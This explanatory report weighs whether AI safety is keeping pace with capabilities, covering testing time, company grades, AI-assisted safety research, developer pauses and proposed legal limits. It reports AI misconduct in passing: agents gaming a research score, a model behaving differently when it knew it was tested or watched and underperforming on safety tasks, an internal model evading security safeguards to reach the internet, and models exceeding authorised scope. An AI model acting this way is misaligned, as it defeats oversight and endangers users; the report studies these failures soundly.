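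If the connection allows 1,000 tasks a day, testing the coding agent against its limit of 1 in 10,000 takes 30 days. A five-day test, even with a perfect record, would rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,700. Limits on computing power also affect results. AISI found that letting agents use more computing power changed both their measured ability and how fast the best models appeared to be improving. A tester with a fixed computing budget might therefore mistake the limits of that budget for a slowdown in progress.

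Some testers get no time at all. In September the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States before releasing it. Even if the models are safe, such gaps make it harder to track safety over time, because measuring a trend requires running the same tests on each generation.

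### Experts' grades for companies

An expert panel can consider evidence that no single score captures. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, uses such a panel for its AI Safety Index. Its staff collect evidence about each company from public documents and a questionnaire. Independent experts then grade the company from A to F in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, governance and "existential safety" (plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities). The overall grade is the average of these grades.

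| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |

The other five companies in the December 2025 edition received a D or D−. As in July, no company received better than a D for existential safety.

The leading companies' grades have risen, but it is hard to know how much of the rise reflects real improvement. The indicators changed between editions, and companies can raise their grades by answering the questionnaire or publishing existing documents. The Chinese developer Zhipu went from D to F and back to D within a year, probably more because the evidence and grading changed than because its conduct worsened and then improved. The institute's campaigning gives it an interest in low grades, though it leaves the grading to the panel.

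A steady grade is also ambiguous. If the experts apply the same standard each year, a company that keeps its C+ while its models become much more dangerous has fallen behind. If they raise the standard as models improve, the same C+ means the company has kept up. The index would be more useful for judging pace if the panel regraded an old company file each year to check whether its standard had changed. Like the grades for written safety frameworks, the index measures a company's practices and provides little direct evidence of how often the company's systems fail.

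### Can AI speed up safety research?

If AI could do much of the work, safety research might keep pace even with few people and short deadlines. The best tasks to give it are those whose results a computer can score. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls these "number-go-up tasks", a phrase borrowed from Joe Carlsmith, and gives examples such as making a model more resistant to jailbreaks or finding a fault deliberately planted in it. Because anyone can check the score, people can delegate such tasks even to an AI they don't fully trust.

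An Anthropic experiment of April 2026 shows what this can achieve. The problem was how to train a strong model using answers from a weaker one, as people may one day have to do with systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap recovered:

(result − weak model's score) / (strong model's best score − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60 and the strong one could score 80 with perfect answers to learn from, a new method that gets the strong model to 75 has recovered 75 per cent of the gap. Anthropic's human researchers recovered 23 per cent in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel, then raised this to 97 per cent in five more days for about $18,000, though some tried to game the score. When Anthropic tried the winning approach on one of its production models, it found no statistically significant improvement.

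The agents were excellent at raising the score, but it was an imperfect guide to what the researchers wanted. People still had to choose the measure, catch the cheating and find out whether the method worked elsewhere. frmsaul accepts this limit and adds that some questions, such as whether a safety technique will still work on smarter models, are hard to turn into a score at all. That question is probably the most important one for judging whether safety is keeping pace.

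The same limit could make AI help capabilities research more. Gleave warned in 2025 that companies might be unable to trust coding agents with alignment work but could still use them to improve capabilities, which are easier to measure. A rough calculation shows the possible size of the effect. If AI makes a share, a, of the work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

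1 / [(1 − a) + a/10]

Suppose a computer can score 90 per cent of the tasks in capabilities research but only 60 per cent of those in safety research, and AI does the scorable tasks ten times as fast as people. Capabilities research then goes 5.3 times as fast and safety research only 2.2 times. Even if AI did its part of the safety work instantly, safety research would go only 2.5 times as fast. These shares are invented, but safety research will speed up less whenever a larger share of it can only be done by people. This suggests that finding reliable ways to score more safety questions would help as much as building better agents.

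frmsaul argues for a broad benchmark of safety research, because capabilities research already has several and the existing safety benchmarks cover only particular skills, such as auditing a model for hidden faults. Researchers could use a broader one to see which tasks they can delegate to which model, and companies might be encouraged to compete for the best score. Some of the work would make models more useful in general, but frmsaul thinks this matters little because capabilities research already gets so much talent and money.

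A high score on such a benchmark would show that a model can do the research, but not that it does its best when nobody is scoring it. The score's correlation with general ability, usually a drawback, would be welcome here. GPT-6 Astra did weaker work on tasks described as safety research, so a useful companion measure would be a model's score on such tasks divided by its score on matched capabilities tasks. Astra's ratio was about 0.6. If developers published this ratio for each new model, a fall would be an early sign that AI was helping capabilities research more than safety research.

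### The indicators together

The table gives the direction of each measure and how strongly the evidence supports using it to judge pace. "Better" and "worse" refer to safety.

| Indicator | Direction | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People working on safety | Better: from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025 | Weak: one person's estimates, and a measure of effort only |
| Scores on public safety benchmarks | Unclear: many rise with general ability | Weak, unless the gain exceeds what greater ability predicts |
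| Effort to defeat the best safeguards | Better, especially against biological misuse | Moderate there, weak for other subjects |
| Time before open-weight models catch up in cybersecurity | Worse: from 6–10 months to 4–7 | Moderate: repeated measurement by one institute |
| Rule-breaking in AISI's cyber tests | Flat across three OpenAI models | Moderate: same type of test, but some cases missed |
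| Unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation | Worse for GPT-6 Astra | Moderate: a direct comparison, with safeguards off |
| Reported incidents | Worse: from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025 | Weak: use and reporting also changed |
| Monitorability | Worse, in some respects faster than expected | Moderate: tests of real models by one institute |
| Useful life of difficult cyber tests | Worse: Zero Energy solved on first use | Strong for cybersecurity, weak for other subjects |
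| Outside testers' time and access | Worse | Moderate: testers' own accounts and press reports |
| Expert grades for leading companies | Slightly better, with none above C+ in December 2025 | Weak: the indicators changed between editions |
| AI's contribution to safety research | Better on tasks a computer can score, unclear on the rest | Weak: few experiments, and results may not carry over |

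## What to do when safety falls behind

A developer whose safeguards are falling behind its models can speed up safety work or slow down model development. OpenAI and Anthropic did some of both in 2026. On 30 November their leaders also asked for common rules, so that a company wouldn't lose ground to its rivals by slowing down.

### The options, from mild to severe

| Response | What it buys | What it costs | Evidence that should start it | Evidence that should end it |
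|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move staff and computing power to safety | More tests and repairs, though people need time to learn new work | Slower progress on new abilities | Safety tests remain unfinished when the next model is ready | Testers finish on time for a whole release cycle |
| Restrict who may use a model | Fewer chances for misuse, by users the company can identify | Lost sales, and honest users go without | A model reaches a dangerous level of ability before its safeguards are strong enough | The safeguards survive adaptive attack for a number of hours fixed in advance |
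| Delay release | Time to repair the finished model | Lost revenue, and customers keep an older model | Tests before release show violations above the limit | New testers can't reproduce the fault |
| Pause training | Time to repair monitors and isolation before a more capable model exists | Idle computers and a smaller lead | Misconduct in training that monitors missed or couldn't contain | Monitors catch planted attempts of the same kind |
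| Limit the use of new models to build their successors | Time for people to study each model before it influences the next | Slower research, especially where AI does much of it | Progress well above its earlier trend | Outside reviewers have studied the model and can check its research |
| Stop | No added risk from more capable models | Their benefits, and a heavy burden of enforcement | A credible risk of irreversible harm that no available safeguard would contain | Independent reviewers accept a safety case for the next system |

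The order is approximate, since limiting research for two weeks disrupts a developer less than delaying a release for a year. As with capability thresholds, the developer should decide beforehand what evidence would start or end a pause. Otherwise, it will be tempted to end the pause when a rival releases something better.

Restricting access to a model lowers the expected harm by reducing exposure. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the misuse expected from a publicly available model by an exposure factor, which is below 1 for restricted access and can exceed 1 for open weights. As a hypothetical example, if vetting customers cut exposure to a fifth, a developer could offer them a model five times as dangerous without raising the expected harm. The paper's factors are also assumptions, so a developer would need evidence from its own customers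 before relying on one.

Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) recommends delaying releases while development continues at full speed. It compares AI models with new drugs, which companies develop in laboratories but can't sell until the drugs pass safety tests. Delaying releases helps with dangers that come from customers. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved.

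### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) attributes the pause to GPT-6 Astra's skill at hacking, which led the company to tighten security and run more safety tests. The pause gave OpenAI time to improve security, but the tests did not settle whether the model was safe. Astra recognised about half of them as tests, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI released the model even though its testers had reported that they could not judge its safety.

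By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a wider pause, covering training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, with few exceptions. Business Standard links the decision to an internal model that got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Infocom, citing TechCrunch, adds that an agent had used a public chatbot during a training task and exposed users' images, and that there had been unauthorised access to government websites.

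On 28 September, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI treated this fault, the one that the company buying the coding agent fears most, as sufficient reason to withhold a finished product.

OpenAI said in September that it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Its leaders' essay of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, mentions the pause in the past tense and says it came "at a real competitive cost". The essay gives no end date and doesn't describe the safeguards that would have justified resuming. TechCrunch asked the company whether the pause was still in force, but Infocom's account includes no answer. Some of the work had evidently restarted, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra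 in November, but the essay doesn't specify whether all of it had, or on what terms.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic says it acted before any comparable incident forced it to. It postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The stated purpose is to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety and security work is not good enough by January. Anthropic itself will judge whether the work is good enough.

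Anthropic has also moved several dozen technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. It now trains and runs its most sensitive models on computers with tightly restricted access. The company has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continue and will recover part of the lost time.

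Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile but detailed account, reports that Anthropic has also paused new general releases until it gets better at flagging misuse. The pause came late, since Anthropic had already released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

Six weeks is short compared with the extra time that Anthropic's chief executive hoped for in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment. Six weeks is about a ninth of a year, and about a third of the time task length takes to double if it doubles every four months.

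Anthropic's other measure, which it describes as an experiment, is a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff may still use the model for safety and security research once they have confirmed that it is safe to run internally.

### Amodei's five principles

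Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that American law should require similar steps of every company at or near the frontier. Mynavi News gives the fullest summary of his principles:

1. Companies assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model, before they use it internally and before they release it. They also disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency or licensed outsiders test and audit the models. Authorities can block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the risk to society is unacceptable.
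3. Embedded evaluators get nearly the same access as employees.
4. A company waits about 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the responsible agency can extend the wait.
5. Models that reach a given level of ability have to meet matching safety and security standards, or the authorities can stop their training or use.

States could set stricter rules in most areas, and a company that obeyed the law could still be liable for harm caused by carelessness.

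The fourth principle is the most unusual. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and a short calculation shows why the comparison is apt. Suppose the new model would let researchers work s times as fast as the old one does. If they have to wait W days, they continue with the old model, and in that time they do work that would have taken W/s days with the new one. The wait therefore delays them by

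W × (1 − 1/s)

With a 60-day wait, the delay is about five days if the new model speeds up research by a tenth, 30 days if it doubles the speed and 54 days if it makes research ten times as fast. The rule therefore causes little delay while AI contributes little, and the most when AI research is close to running by itself. Even if research became almost instantaneous, a developer that waited 60 to 90 days each time could produce only four to six generations a year. A 14-day wait would allow 26, which is too many for people to study properly.

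The limit depends on the definition of a "much more capable" model. A developer that split one large improvement into several small ones might never have to wait, so the agency would need to measure improvement from the last model that had completed a waiting period, not just from the previous version.

The blogger thezvi supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that the law can make them hard to game. Anthropic already has one safety framework to comply with California's law and another as its own policy. Testing has the same weakness, since the large companies test their models anyway. Under the second and fifth principles, much would depend on whether an authority was willing to block a model and how strong the evidence had to be.

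### Limits tied to perplexity and monitorability

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay a few hours after Amodei's. They propose limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman also want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

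To set the thresholds, Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, used alongside other tests. A language model reads text in tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens in the test, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

A lower score means better predictions. At 0.99, the model gives the right token a probability of about 37 per cent on average (using the geometric mean), and at 0.76 about 47 per cent.

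OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the company's own perplexity scores. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further major abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Perplexity is appealing mainly because a developer can measure it without guessing which dangerous ability will appear next. He proposes that developers agree not to pass a first perplexity limit until they have reached a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to reading models' written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not specify the first limit or a date.

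Scores are hard to compare between companies because each company divides text into tokens differently. Suppose a test text contains 1,000 bytes. Model A divides it into 250 tokens and scores 0.80 per token, a total of 200. Model B divides it into 200 longer tokens and scores 0.95 per token, a total of 190. B looks worse per token but predicts the whole text better. Dividing each total by the number of bytes (and by ln 2, to convert it to bits) removes this problem. A then scores 0.289 bits per byte and B scores 0.274.

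Scores also depend on the text used for the test. OpenAI's scores are based on its own code, which outsiders don't have, so they can't check them. A model trained on similar code would also have an advantage over one trained mostly on novels. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, who reported a score of 0.819 for his company's MAI-2 Base. That score is directly comparable with OpenAI's only because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use its test data. A neutral body could keep a secret collection of text and test every company's models on it, but it would have to replace the text before the models learned it.

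Perplexity also doesn't measure what models gain after pretraining. OpenAI's published scores show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of that progress, which came from reasoning and other later training. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly a measurement artefact, while thezvi thinks this is possible but unlikely.

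Near the bottom of the scale, a limit that looked cautious could also permit a very large gain in ability. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If it were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.94 would remove about an eighth of the avoidable error, while a fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half.

Monitorability is more directly connected to risk than perplexity is, and Altman and Brockman want it to be the main test at the first threshold. Before training a stronger version, the coding agent's developer might have to show that monitors still catch nine in ten planted violations by the new one. Perplexity would then show when a developer must stop and check, and monitorability would show whether it may continue.

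Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* lists what the essay leaves undecided, including who would verify the limits and what would happen to a company that broke them. It also identifies the main disagreement with Amodei, who wants standards set in law, whereas OpenAI relies on standards agreed between companies. Altman, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), calls his proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

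### A trigger based on the rate of progress

Anterola and colleagues offer a more concrete way to decide when AI is speeding up its own development. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they base thresholds on expected harm. Automated AI research could make many different harms worse, so they base its threshold on the speed of progress instead. Their procedure is to measure progress, establish its normal trend, and check whether a new model breaks that trend.

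Epoch AI's Capabilities Index can illustrate how such a rule might work. The threshold, scatter and number of models below are hypothetical and do not come from the paper.

The inputs are the date and index score of each new leading model. The baseline is 15 points a year, roughly Epoch's estimate since April 2024. Scores don't fall exactly on a line, so suppose they scatter around it in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that developers release eight leading models a year. The rule raises an alarm when a model scores more than a fixed number of points above the line. If progress speeds up to k times the baseline, a typical model reaches a threshold of T points after

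T / [15 × (k − 1)] years

| Threshold above the trend | Chance of at least one false alarm in a year | Time to reach it if progress doubles | Time to reach it if progress is 1.4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 75% | 1.6 months | 4 months |
| 4 points | 17% | 3.2 months | 8 months |
| 6 points | 1% | 4.8 months | 12 months |

A regulator could use two thresholds, because a low one alone would interrupt research for no reason in most years and a high one alone might trigger a response a generation late. A false alarm does little harm if it only starts an inquiry, so at 4 points, outside reviewers would examine how much of the research AI was doing. At 6 points, a longer waiting period would begin.

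The baseline matters at least as much as the threshold. Before April 2024 the index rose by about 8 points a year. A rule with that baseline and a 4-point threshold would have raised an alarm about seven months after progress sped up, but under a rule based on the newer trend, the same growth would count as normal. If the regulator updates the baseline every year, a gradual acceleration may never trigger the rule. The regulator should fix the baseline in advance and be required to justify any change.

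Progress can speed up enough to set off an alarm for reasons other than AI taking over research. Much of the progress after 2024, for example, came from reasoning models. This is another reason to begin with an inquiry. The measurement can also be very uncertain, as METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 for Anthropic's acceleration shows. A typical model would take more than two years to reach the 4-point threshold at 1.1, but less than two months at 2.9.

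The rule also needs scores for models that companies use internally but haven't released, because a public index would show an acceleration only after those models, or their successors, had reached customers. A developer could avoid an alarm by submitting a weaker version or holding back its best scores, so embedded evaluators would have to run the tests or at least check them.

### Are the measures good enough to enforce?

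Business Standard points out that there is no agreed measure of how far AI may exceed human ability before it should face restrictions, and no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help train its successor. The thresholds paper supports the complaint, since Anterola and colleagues found the public evidence on biological weapons too thin to justify a numerical limit. Their calculation for cyberattacks starts from an estimate of about $500 billion in annual damage, with a 90 per cent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

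This is a good reason not to make perplexity a legal limit yet. It is a much weaker reason to oppose rules that need little measurement, such as incident reporting or a waiting period. Those rules will sometimes restrict a harmless model, so they should include an appeal process and an expiry date.

Developers and governments can also prepare to slow down before deciding whether they need to. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan recommend "low-regret" actions, which would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. They cite a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies asked the government to support work on the technical and governance tools needed for deliberate pacing.

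### Rivals, incumbents and the case for a ban

A company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. Rodriguez notes that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Financial commitments make waiting even harder. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over ten years, about 80 per cent of which it can't cancel.

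A national law would bind domestic rivals but not foreign ones. Amodei thinks leading American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A single six-week delay fits easily within that lead, but repeated waiting periods might not. If each 90-day wait shortened the lead by 90 days, two model generations would use up a six-month lead. Amodei therefore supports tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. These may preserve the lead, but they make cooperation harder. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China dismissed Amodei's September proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins".

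Critics also suspect that the leading companies want rules their smaller competitors can't afford. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who predicts a queue of models waiting for government tests while China moves ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, says Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would have the power to stop it.

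Amodei's rules would apply only at or near the frontier, so most start-ups, which build on other companies' models, would not be covered. But a new company trying to reach the frontier would face heavy costs under rules that the existing leaders had helped write. Public funding for the tests would reduce those costs, and a deadline for the regulator would shorten the wait. Courts could review decisions to stop a model, though someone would still have to decide quickly in an emergency.

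Others think these proposals ask for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. If the first serious failure could be irreversible, a 90-day study period offers little protection, because people may need years to understand a model or may never understand it. A ban would avoid having to judge each new model's safeguards, but it would still need a definition of superintelligence that inspectors could measure models against. It would also leave the problem of foreign developers unsolved.

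Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed companies could do so safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes they can or how he would find out if he was wrong. thezvi also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. If so, Amodei's objection is mainly about enforcement, which better inspection could address. Otherwise, his case depends on the benefits of AI and his confidence that developers can make it safe.
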